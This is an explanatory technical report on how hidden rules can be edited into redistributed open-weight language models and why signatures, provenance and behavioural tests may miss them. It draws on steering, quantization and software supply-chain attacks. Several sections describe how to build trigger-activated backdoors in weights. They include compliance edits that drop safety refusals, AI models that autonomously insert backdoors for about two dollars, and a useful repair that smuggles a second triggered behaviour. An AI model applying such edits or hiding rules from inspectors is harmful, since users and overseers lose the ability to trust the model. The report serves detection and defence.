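# Detecting and attesting activation-level edits in redistributed open-weight models

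## Open-weight models, their redistribution and the problem of undisclosed edits

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, change it, and publish the changed version. The main place to share these models is the hub run by the company Hugging Face. It had 2,669,500 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A repository is a folder that typically holds the weights, configuration files and a model card, where the publisher describes the model.

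Users often get a model from someone other than its developer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the hub's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that new intermediaries had emerged who compress, retrain and repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the last year of that period, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other developers' models in compressed form, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, had 9.6%. Downloads are a rough measure of use because a lot of software fetches models automatically. To limit this distortion, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day.

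Most of these intermediaries presumably work honestly and provide a useful service, since a compressed copy is often the only version that fits on a laptop. But whoever makes a copy can also change how the model behaves without disclosing it. The change may not be visible in the file's size, its format or the model's answers to everyday questions.

Suppose a third party publishes a 4-bit (heavily compressed) copy of a chat model with 8 billion weights, referred to here as the example copy. The publisher declares one added rule, that the model refuses requests for legal advice. This rule is harmless, and some buyers may want it. Anyone deciding whether to accept the copy needs to know whether it contains the declared rule and no other.

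### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream. The list starts as a stored vector for the token. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, and that addition remains unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token. If someone adds an extra vector partway through the layers, the remaining layers process it exactly as if the model had computed it.

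Activations are the numbers a layer computes for a given input. They exist only while the model runs, unlike the weights, which are stored in the model file and stay the same from one prompt to the next. An inspector can therefore read the weights without running the model, but has to run it on a chosen input to examine its activations.

A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately, and in the standard design it holds about two-thirds of the model's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read this block as a store of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

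$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $k_i$ is a key, $v_i$ is the value that belongs to it, and $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in the direction of the key. Each pair thus works like a small if-then: the better the input matches key $i$, the more of value $i$ the block adds to the running list.

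To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 training passages that most strongly matched each one. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows. Lower layers generally held surface patterns, while upper layers held topics. The keys work in combination, however. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it. The key-value picture is therefore good at explaining how this block can store a rule, but much less useful for identifying which pair of vectors is responsible for a given answer.

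That model was small and is now old. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) rechecked the idea on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the example copy. The older design used one match score to weight each value. Newer models multiply two, the second being the gate, but the output is still a weighted sum of values. Ye and colleagues compared the block's own keys with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into simpler features. People reading the results found recognisable concepts about as easily in either. The automatic scores are weaker evidence. On a test of whether the features reveal properties of a text, such as its sentiment, a model with random weights scored 0.837, close to Llama's middle layer (0.876) and the autoencoder (0.879).

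### Edits, rules and triggers

A steering vector is a direction which, when someone adds it to a model's activations, shifts the model towards some behaviour, such as cheerfulness or refusal. An activation-level edit is any change that its maker designs as a shift of this sort. The editor can apply the shift while the model runs or store it in the weights, and a line of algebra in Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, shows how closely the two are related. If a layer multiplies its activations $a$ by a matrix $W$, then the outputs of an edited model and its base model differ by

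$$W_{\text{post}}\, a - W_{\text{base}}\, a = \Delta W\, a$$

The base model is the released model from which someone made the copy, and $\Delta W$ is the copy's weights minus the base model's. Changing the weights therefore also changes what the layer adds to the running list, by an amount that depends on the input. If an activation has no component in the directions that $\Delta W$ acts on, its product with $\Delta W$ is zero, and the layer does what it did before.

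A conditional rule is an edit that acts only when the input or the activations meet some condition. Refusing to give legal advice is an example, and conditional activation steering is one published way to build such a rule. The trigger of a hidden rule is the input feature that switches it on. A backdoor is an undisclosed rule that serves someone other than the user. In the typical backdoor Zhong and Raghunathan describe, a string placed anywhere in a prompt makes the model drop its safety constraints.

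The declared rule and the hidden one can work the same way, by matching a pattern and adding a shift to the activations. An inspector should expect to find traces of a conditional rule in the example copy, because the publisher declared one. The hard part is showing that the declared rule accounts for all of the traces.

### From the developer to the user

The developer alone decides what the weights are in the original release. This release usually stores each weight at full precision, which today mostly means 16 bits, and the common format is safetensors. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of every matrix, and the raw numbers follow it. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle, an older format that could run code on the machine that opened the file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page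 says that loading a safetensors file cannot do this, but the model in the file can still have a backdoor.

Other people then adapt the model. Fine-tuners train it further on new data, which can change any of its weights. Fine-tuning is common. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on the hub in July 2025. Adapter makers leave the main weights unchanged and publish a small set of extra matrices, often in a form called LoRA, which users load alongside the base model. Anyone can also merge an adapter into the main weights, and the merged model has no separate adapter file to examine.

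A merger combines several models into one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives a common recipe: $W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$, where $B$ is the shared base model, the $W_i$ are its fine-tuned descendants, and the $\lambda_i$ are the mixing weights. Each parent's difference from the base is scaled up or down and added to the base. An honest merger can therefore pass on part of a rule that someone else hid in one of the parents.

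Then someone quantizes the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the usual steps for making a 4-bit file. The quantizer converts the developer's release into a 16-bit file in the GGUF format, and often runs the model on some text to estimate which weights matter most. A program then divides the weights into blocks and gives each weight a 4-bit code and each block a shared scale. A weight is roughly its code times the scale, plus an offset in some formats. For a model with 7 billion weights, this shrinks the file from about 15 gigabytes to 4.4.

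As Liu and Tsai point out, the person who quantizes a model usually supplies the 16-bit conversion, the calibration statistics and everything in the file other than the weights, and could insert an edit before or after rounding. Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, so a number-by-number comparison of the example copy with its base model would show differences almost everywhere, whether or not anyone had added a rule.

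A single GGUF file contains a model's weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a chat template and metadata. The chat template is a short script that arranges the conversation into the form the model expects, so editing it can change the model's answers without changing the weights. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has optional free-text fields for the parent model, the source and the name of the person who quantized the file. According to the specification, any deviation from the original weights should be recorded, but a program will load the file without that record.

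After a publisher uploads a model to a hub, anyone who controls the publisher's account can replace the files, and so, in principle, can the hub's operator. Hugging Face's field for naming a base model is optional and unverified, and more than 60% of the models on the hub do not document their parentage.

Whoever runs the model is the last party who can alter its behavior. Debian's manual for *llama-server*, a widely used program for running GGUF files, lists options to load adapters, add steering vectors (called control vectors in the manual) over a chosen range of layers, and override metadata. An example that Debian ships with the same software takes a 4-bit Llama 3 model and adds a control vector from a separate small file to layers 10 to 31, at strength 0.8, without changing a single bit of the weight file. Users control these options when they run the model on their own machines, but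 in a hosted service the operator controls them and the customer sees only the answers.

### Four questions about a copy

Inspectors rely on three tools from computer security. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and even a one-bit change gives a different hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, but anyone with the matching public key can check. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made, tested or ran a file.

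Someone who checks a copy with these and other tools can answer one of four questions. A copy with a good answer to any of them could still contain a hidden rule, as the example copy shows.

| Question | Good evidence for the example copy | How a hidden rule could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | The publisher's valid signature on the files | The publisher added the rule before signing |
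| Which model does it come from? | Weights that closely match a known 8-billion-weight chat model | The rule changes too little to spoil the match |
| How did its maker produce it? | An independent rebuild from the declared inputs gives the same file, bit for bit | The declared inputs already contained the rule |
| What does it do? | It refuses legal questions and answers everything else normally | No test prompt contained the trigger |

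People confuse the top row with the others most easily, because signing is the first check the field has adopted. Developers have begun to sign their original weights, but the user of a quantized copy runs a different file. The quantizer could sign that file too, but Liu and Tsai explain that this doesn't help much, because a dishonest quantizer's signature on a backdoored copy is as valid as an honest quantizer's, and no signature shows that the copy was made from the developer's weights. To check that, someone has to redo the conversion and compare the results.

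Reproducing a redistributed copy requires records that publishers don't keep. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded the full build environment (the compiler, its settings and the type of processor), which can affect the exact bits of the output. GGUF has no field for this information, so the omission is not a sign of bad faith. But it means that most popular copies have no checkable record of how they were made.

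An unsigned copy from an anonymous account, with no parent model listed on its card, may still be a faithful compression of the base model. Missing provenance information is a reason to look further, but it is hardly evidence of tampering on a hub where most models lack such information.

### What the editor can do and what the user knows

The threat is an editor who can write to the weights before release. This may be the publisher, an employee, or someone earlier in the chain whose work the publisher reused. A publisher who edits the weights also writes the model card, fills in the metadata and holds the signing key. It is prudent to assume that the editor has read about the usual checks. The editor cannot forge other people's signatures or alter the base model that the developer released. A backdoor that the developer put into the base model is a separate, harder problem, because comparing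 the copy with the base will not reveal it.

The user has the files and can run them, and can usually get the base model too, but doesn't know the trigger or even whether there is one. Guessing the trigger is hopeless in general, because a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, allows about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> strings of just three tokens.

Studying the activations on ordinary prompts does not solve this problem. Zhong and Raghunathan tried it on a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to activations from a mixture of prompts. The method separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the mixture contained 313 of them but failed when it contained 10, and a person inspecting the example copy would have none.

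## How a conditional rule is added to a model, openly or covertly

Researchers have published open methods for building both parts of a conditional rule, the test on the input and the change in the model's behaviour. These methods are the best guide to what a hidden rule looks like inside a model, because a hidden rule needs the same two parts.

### Steering with a vector

Activation steering works on a model while it runs. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the activation $h$ with

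$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. If $\alpha$ is small the model may behave as before, and if it is large the text can fall apart, so people usually search by hand for a strength and a set of layers that work.

To find $v$, one runs the model on inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest and compares the activations. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the development of this method. Activation Addition, from 2023, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, for example "Hate" from "Love". Two words differ in more than one way, so the result from a single pair is noisy. Contrastive Activation Addition therefore averages the differences over many pairs, and differences that the pairs don't share tend to cancel. If one pair differs by (2, 1) and another by (2, −1), the average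 is (2, 0).

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built a refusal vector from 10,000 contrasting pairs. They made the pairs by combining each of 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful reply. In one pair, "Explain dark matter" is followed by "Sorry I can't" on one side and "Sure! Let me" on the other. The instruction is the same on both sides, so the direction that separates them should represent refusal rather than dark matter. To find this direction, they averaged the activations over the opening words, centred them, and took the first principal component. They did this separately for each layer, because a model represents the same behaviour differently at different depths.

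### Adding a condition

Plain steering affects every input. With the refusal vector added, a small Qwen chat model declined even to name two countries that use the euro. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second vector, the condition vector $c$, which represents a kind of prompt. The vector that changes what the model does, which they call the behaviour vector, is still $v$. The full rule is

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\, c$$

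Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

For a two-dimensional example, let $c = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = 0.5$. For $h = (3, 4)$, the part along $c$ is $(3, 0)$. The dot product of these two vectors is 9 and their lengths are 5 and 3, so the score is 9/15 = 0.6 and the rule fires. If $\alpha v$ is $(0, 2)$, the activation becomes $(3, 6)$. For $h = (1, 5)$, the part along $c$ is $(1, 0)$ and the score is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.2, so the program does not change the activation. The score depends only on direction, so $(30, 40)$ also gets 0.6. So does $(-3, 4)$, because the projection changes sign along with the first coordinate.

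Lee and colleagues extracted condition vectors much as they did behaviour vectors, except that they averaged over the whole prompt. For the harmful-request vector, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. An automatic search then picked the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as a match. In Hermes 2 Pro, the program ran the test at layer 7, and the rule fired when the score was below 0.048. They also passed the projection through a squashing function (tanh) to make the results more predictable. Once a prompt matches, the program adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the answer.

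They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used for building the rule. These are the refusal rates they gave for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful, with the rule | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
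| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. The method is effective but not exact. With the rule, Qwen refused 11 harmless prompts that it used to answer and still answered about 42 of the harmful ones.

The example copy's declared rule is to refuse legal advice. Lee and colleagues made a condition vector for legal opinions too, by contrasting 700 legal prompts with 3,500 from five other categories. They also reversed the rule so that a model would answer only one kind of prompt and refuse everything else. This worked less well for legal opinions than for hate speech, which is further in meaning from the other categories. A legal-advice rule therefore probably doesn't separate legal questions cleanly from others.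 If an inspector sees the example copy refuse a few questions that have little to do with law, the declared rule may just be misfiring.

### Where a rule can live

Conditional steering, as published, does not change the model's weights. The program that runs the model stores the vectors and checks the condition. But a rule with much the same effect can be stored in several other places, and its location determines what an inspector can find.

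| Where the rule lives | What changes on disk | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The program, not the weight file | Nothing in the weights; the rule disappears when another program runs the same file |
| Separate vector file | One small extra file | The extra file and the setting that loads it |
| Adapter | Extra matrices, usually in their own file | The adapter file, unless someone has merged it into the weights |
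| Low-rank weight change | Up to every entry of one or more matrices; the file size stays the same | Nothing, without the base model for comparison |
| A few neurons | A few thousand numbers in the weight file; the file size stays the same | Nothing, without the base model for comparison |

Someone who runs the model locally can choose the program that runs it, but some repositories include their own Python code for the loader to run, and that code could contain a conditional rule.

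Vector files are small compared with a model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token, so one vector per layer comes to 131,072 numbers, or about 262 kilobytes at 16 bits. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes. People already share such files. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, took a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B answer in capital letters from a public Hugging Face repository of steering vectors. A vector doesn't specify when it should be applied, so a conditional rule also requires a test in the program.

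An adapter is more flexible. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes steering and fine-tuning in a common notation, in which steering changes $h$ to $h + \delta h$ and fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \delta W$. The shift $\delta h$ can depend on $h$. In one form, the adapter multiplies the activation by a small matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another small matrix to produce the shift. Such an adapter can contain both a test and a response, but it needs software that supports it. The common LoRA adapter has no nonlinear function of its own, so anyone can merge it into an ordinary weight matrix.

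The example copy is a plain weight file, so it cannot contain Lee and colleagues' rule in its published form. Some kinds of steering do fit into weights exactly. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the algebra for removing a direction $d$, of length one, from the output of a matrix $W$:

$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top} W$$

The new matrix gives the same output as removing the direction at run time. A matrix alone cannot add a constant vector, because it multiplies its input, so an input of zero always gives an output of zero. To add a constant, a layer needs a bias, which is a stored vector that it adds to every output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that in a layer with a bias, adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing the bias. Llama 3 models have no biases in these layers, so an added bias would appear as an extra entry in the file's list of tensors.

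In a model without biases, a weight edit can closely approximate adding a fixed vector. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that some activations in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model of this type, barely vary from one input to the next. A weight change that acts only on those activations therefore adds nearly the same vector every time. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as such an edit.

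The condition is harder to imitate in the weights. The published test turns the rule fully on or off, whereas the effect of changing a single matrix grows in proportion to the activations that reach it. The nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block can approximate an on/off switch, but the weights have no stored flag to keep the rule on for the rest of the answer. A refusal rule in the example copy's weights would therefore behave somewhat differently from the same rule in program code, and "refuses legal advice" would not fully describe it.

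### The footprint of a small change

The simplest change to a matrix is a rank-one change, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another:

$$\Delta W = u\,v^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\, a = (v \cdot a)\, u$$

In this formula, the product $v \cdot a$ measures how closely the incoming activation $a$ matches $v$. The vector $u$ is the shift, and the layer adds more of it when the match is closer. For example, if $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 0, 1)$, the change is a matrix with rows $(3, 0, 1)$ and $(6, 0, 2)$.

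In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the last matrix of each feed-forward block is 4,096 by 14,336. A rank-one change can alter all 58.7 million of its entries, but it can be specified with only 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers. The number of altered entries is therefore a poor measure of an edit's complexity. A rank-16 LoRA adapter is the sum of 16 rank-one changes, so it takes 294,912 numbers for this matrix.

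An edit can also be tiny by either measure. In the gated design that current models use, each feed-forward neuron has a key, a gate and a value. At a width of 4,096, these total 12,288 weights, or about 0.00015% of an 8-billion-weight model. Small edits can still have large effects. Syed fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, choosing those with the largest gradients (a weight's gradient measures how much it affects the training error). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the share answered correctly within 4,096 tokens rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it only to 16.3%, so the choice of weights mattered far more than their number.

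All of these counts assume that the inspector can subtract the base model from the copy exactly, which 4-bit rounding prevents.

### A repair written by a language model

In November 2026, an edit of this kind became famous. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights, without gradient training. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating the same lines when it reasons. Astra found a cause of this in the weights and changed 0.016% of them.

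Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the released logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and subtracted the average activation for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The result was a loop direction $u$, extracted much as one would extract a steering vector. Astra then looked at the final matrices of the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of such a matrix is one of the block's value vectors, and Astra changed 64 columns per layer according to

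$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top} w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra settled on $\alpha = 6$, so a column that used to add an amount $a$ of the loop direction now adds $-5a$. The change to each matrix is rank one. The whole edit changes 131,072 entries, but besides the list of edited columns, it takes only 1,152 numbers to describe: 1,024 for the direction and one for each of the 128 columns.

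Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) counted this result among the claims that rested on solid measurements. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%, which is consistent with the edit stopping loops. But there was only one run per budget, and with a budget of 25 trial runs of the model instead of 50, the repaired model reached only 14.1%.

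The edit removed an obstacle and did not teach the model any mathematics. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, hardly improved when Astra tried to repair it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain also shrinks sharply when the model's answers are sampled with different settings. The gain holds up well under the original settings, where Barry measured 50.9% for the edited model and Syed measured 52.1%.

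It is debatable how new this kind of editing was. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego, 2026) showed that it amounts to activation steering, because it pushes the activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. Barry matched Astra's accuracy with a standard optimisation method that changed only 16,291 weights. This matters to someone inspecting a copy because an edit designed as a shift in activations ended up inside an ordinary weight file, in about ten hours and without any training.

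### Why honest and covert rules share one form

A conditional steering rule consists of a condition vector, a threshold, a choice of whether the rule applies above or below it, a behaviour vector, that vector's strength, and the layers used. None of these settings indicates why the editor chose it. Reversing the sign of the refusal vector makes the model refuse less, and Lee and colleagues did this to remove refusals for chosen categories of prompt. Reversing the threshold comparison makes the rule apply to everything except the chosen category. A rule that refuses legal advice and a rule that removes the model's safety limits when a code phrase appears can use the same formula with different settings.

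Covert rules can't be identified by how carefully they avoid ordinary inputs, because honest editors want their rules to do the same. A well-made legal-advice rule leaves other questions alone, as does a backdoor designed to stay hidden, so measuring the effect on ordinary inputs doesn't distinguish them.

Even an honest label on a steering vector, tested at one strength, can be wrong at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These vectors were trained to behave oddly, so the results do not show that vectors from averaged differences often do.

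The argument concerns the form of the rules, so weight inspection might still find statistics that reveal particular covert edits. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra did no better than chance at telling backdoored adapters from harmless ones from their weights alone. A backdoor differs from an honest rule only in its purpose and whether it was disclosed, and neither is a property of the weights.

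### Hidden rules in plain weight files

Ordinary steering makes a poor backdoor, because it affects every prompt and needs a modified program. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, showed that neither limitation is fundamental. They stored a shift towards compliance in the weights of safety-trained chat models, where it acts when a trigger is present and has little effect otherwise. For Llama-2-7b-chat, they measured how often the model gave real help with harmful requests in four test sets:

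| Test set | Unedited, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Misuse | 6.1% | 9.7% | 80.4% |
| DNA | 11.2% | 5.0% | 80.1% |
| DAN | 28.7% | 30.1% | 85.4% |

The trigger had almost no effect on the unedited model, so the edit accounts for the last column. The edited model could easily pass a standard safety evaluation. An inspector without the trigger can only compare the two middle columns of the table, where the largest increase is 3.6 percentage points, on Misuse, and the edited model was safer than the original on DNA. Someone who had only the edited model would learn even less, since the unedited rates range from 0.3% to 28.7% depending on the test set.

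Making such an edit used to require a person who knew where in the model to intervene. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave DeepSeek Flash, a cheap general-purpose model, a plain-language description of a hidden rule and let it edit three open models with up to 3 billion weights. Under the rule, an edited model should label positive reviews as negative when a trigger was present. Across 18 sessions, the edited models mislabeled an average of 99.2% of triggered positive reviews, and their general capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the base models. Each session cost about $1.74. In 17 sessions, the editor made a rank-one change. In the other, it rewrote a single neuron with 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

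Flipping one label is much easier than changing how a chat model behaves over a whole conversation, so these success rates may not carry over. The editor also had labelled examples and could test its changes on the model. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, studied editors that had no labelled examples, could not test their changes, and worked from plain-language instructions. Even so, an inspector can no longer assume that a publisher needs expertise or much money to put a hidden rule into a small model.

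### A useful repair that carried a second behaviour

A user who asks for one improvement might receive an edit that changes only 0.016% of the weights, confirm the improvement, and accept the edit. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, tested whether a confirmed improvement is a good reason to trust such a small edit, using the repair that Astra wrote for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

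Astra's repair covers 131,072 entries and changes the stored value of 130,188 of them. Mendoza-Smith left every other weight in the model unchanged and used gradient-based optimisation to find new values for these 130,188 that would keep the gain in mathematics and add a harmless second behaviour. The model was to begin its output with a fixed marker phrase when a prompt ended with a particular metadata tag. Mendoza-Smith did not test whether a language model could find the values unaided.

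On 283 IFEval prompts not used to build the patch, the marker appeared in 268 cases with the tag (94.7%), none without it, and one with a similar but wrong tag. On IFBench, a second set of instruction-following prompts, it appeared in 94.4% of cases with the tag, one case without a tag, and 17 of 284 cases with a similar tag (6.0%). The rule therefore leaked a little, mostly on prompts with a similar tag, which an inspector would have no reason to try.

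The altered repair still improved the model's mathematics. On the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, it solved 905 of 1,319 problems, and the honest repair solved 892. On MATH-500, the altered repair scored 50.5%, the honest repair 51.5% and the base model 7.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two repairs ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a small loss is possible. The marker appeared in none of the 2,000 MATH-500 answers, so a user who checked the repair on the benchmark it was meant to improve would have seen the promised gain and no sign of anything else.

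The evidence is less clear for instruction following. The altered repair followed instructions on 167 of the 283 IFEval prompts, and the honest repair on 171. Mendoza-Smith had decided in advance to count the ability as preserved only if the data ruled out a loss of more than five points, and the data did not rule that out. An inspector might notice a loss of that size if the honest repair were available for comparison.

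To check whether the result was a fluke, Mendoza-Smith fixed the recipe and ran it three more times, at about $9 per run. The new versions produced the marker on 56 or 57 of 64 prompts with the tag, compared with 58 for the original. All three missed the target of 58 that Mendoza-Smith had set beforehand, but over repeated trials their rates were close to the original's.

Mendoza-Smith tested one small model with one repair and one harmless phrase, and did not try to detect the patch or claim that such patches are common or hard to detect. But the result is enough to show that an edit can be small and have a measured benefit and still contain another rule. If the publisher of the example copy showed that all the changes lay in a few columns of two matrices, and that the copy reliably refused to give legal advice, those columns could still hold another rule.

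The room for a hidden change depends on what the publisher declares. If the publisher lists only the altered positions, all 130,188 numbers in those positions can take any value. Astra's repair can be described much more tightly, since one direction and 128 multipliers determine all its changes, up to rounding. Mendoza-Smith's patch did not have to keep that form. A user who had the base model, the direction and the multipliers could recompute the honest repair and see that the altered one had different values.

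## What software and model-hub incidents show about which checks are needed

People installed software from strangers long before they downloaded models from them, and the many attacks that exploited this have left a useful record. In the best-known cases, investigators worked out where attackers introduced the change and why existing checks missed it. Several recent attacks on model hubs used models to deliver ordinary malware, which is a different problem from a hidden rule in the weights and much easier to detect by inspection.

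### Three attacks on software

In 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly shipped a backdoor in Orion, its network-monitoring program. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken control of the machine that built Orion. Their malware waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate, as it did with every release, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

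The altered Orion software had a genuine signature, so checking the signature would not have exposed the change. A programmer reviewing the source code would have found nothing wrong either, because the altered file existed only while the build was running. Building Orion again on a separate machine and comparing the results would have exposed the change, but customers didn't have the source code. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network. It had begun investigating after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

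The 2018 attack on event-stream began when the package's author, who no longer used it, gave the publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to help. Developers downloaded this small JavaScript package about two million times a week from npm, the main registry for such packages. The volunteer made event-stream depend on a second package, and a later version of that package contained encrypted code that was missing from its public source. The decryption key was the one-line description of a particular bitcoin wallet program. This description acted as a trigger, so the code did nothing in any other project, and nearly everyone who ran or tested the package would have seen normal behaviour. The attack needed no break-in, and npm had no reason to object, since the new maintainer had every right to publish. The code was discovered weeks later because it used an outdated encryption function,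 which made a warning appear on developers' screens.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. Linux distributions usually build such tools from a release archive. The XZ archive contained a build script that did not match the public repository, and the script extracted hidden code from what looked like damaged test files. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service, and nobody could have found it by trying keys. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ.

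Jia Tan had signed the archives too. Comparing them with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone was not suspicious. People inspecting compressed models face the same problem on a larger scale, because rounding changes almost every weight.

A check on the publisher's identity would have passed in all three cases, because the attacker either had the right to publish or controlled a machine whose output the company would sign. The discoveries also owed an uncomfortable amount to luck. They came from an unfamiliar phone, a warning message and a slow login, all side effects that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

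### A true provenance statement on a malicious package

Since then, software registries have adopted provenance attestations, which are stronger evidence than a publisher's signature. An attestation names the repository and the automated process that produced a package. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages, all with valid attestations, under the name of TanStack, a widely used collection of JavaScript tools. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the main standard for attestations, describes how they did it.

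The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository, and got code to run inside the trusted repository. That code planted altered files in a cache of downloaded packages, which the official release process loaded the next time it ran. The altered files read a publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm, bypassing the step meant to decide whether to publish. The packages' attestations named the correct repository, process and branch.

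devtake calls this the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, a level meant to make provenance hard to forge. Nobody forged anything here. The official process really did run, with hostile code inside it. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders, one of whom telephoned the maintainers.

Suppose the example copy came with an attestation that a well-known build service had compressed a named base model. This would rule out the possibility that the publisher lied about using that service, but not that something else got into the build. To check for that, someone would have to repeat the compression from clean inputs, without reusing anything from the original build, and compare the two files.

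### Malware in and around model files

The simplest attacks on model hubs put a malicious program in a repository, with or without model weights. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a Hugging Face repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that downloaded software for stealing passwords and other data. It was among the hub's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

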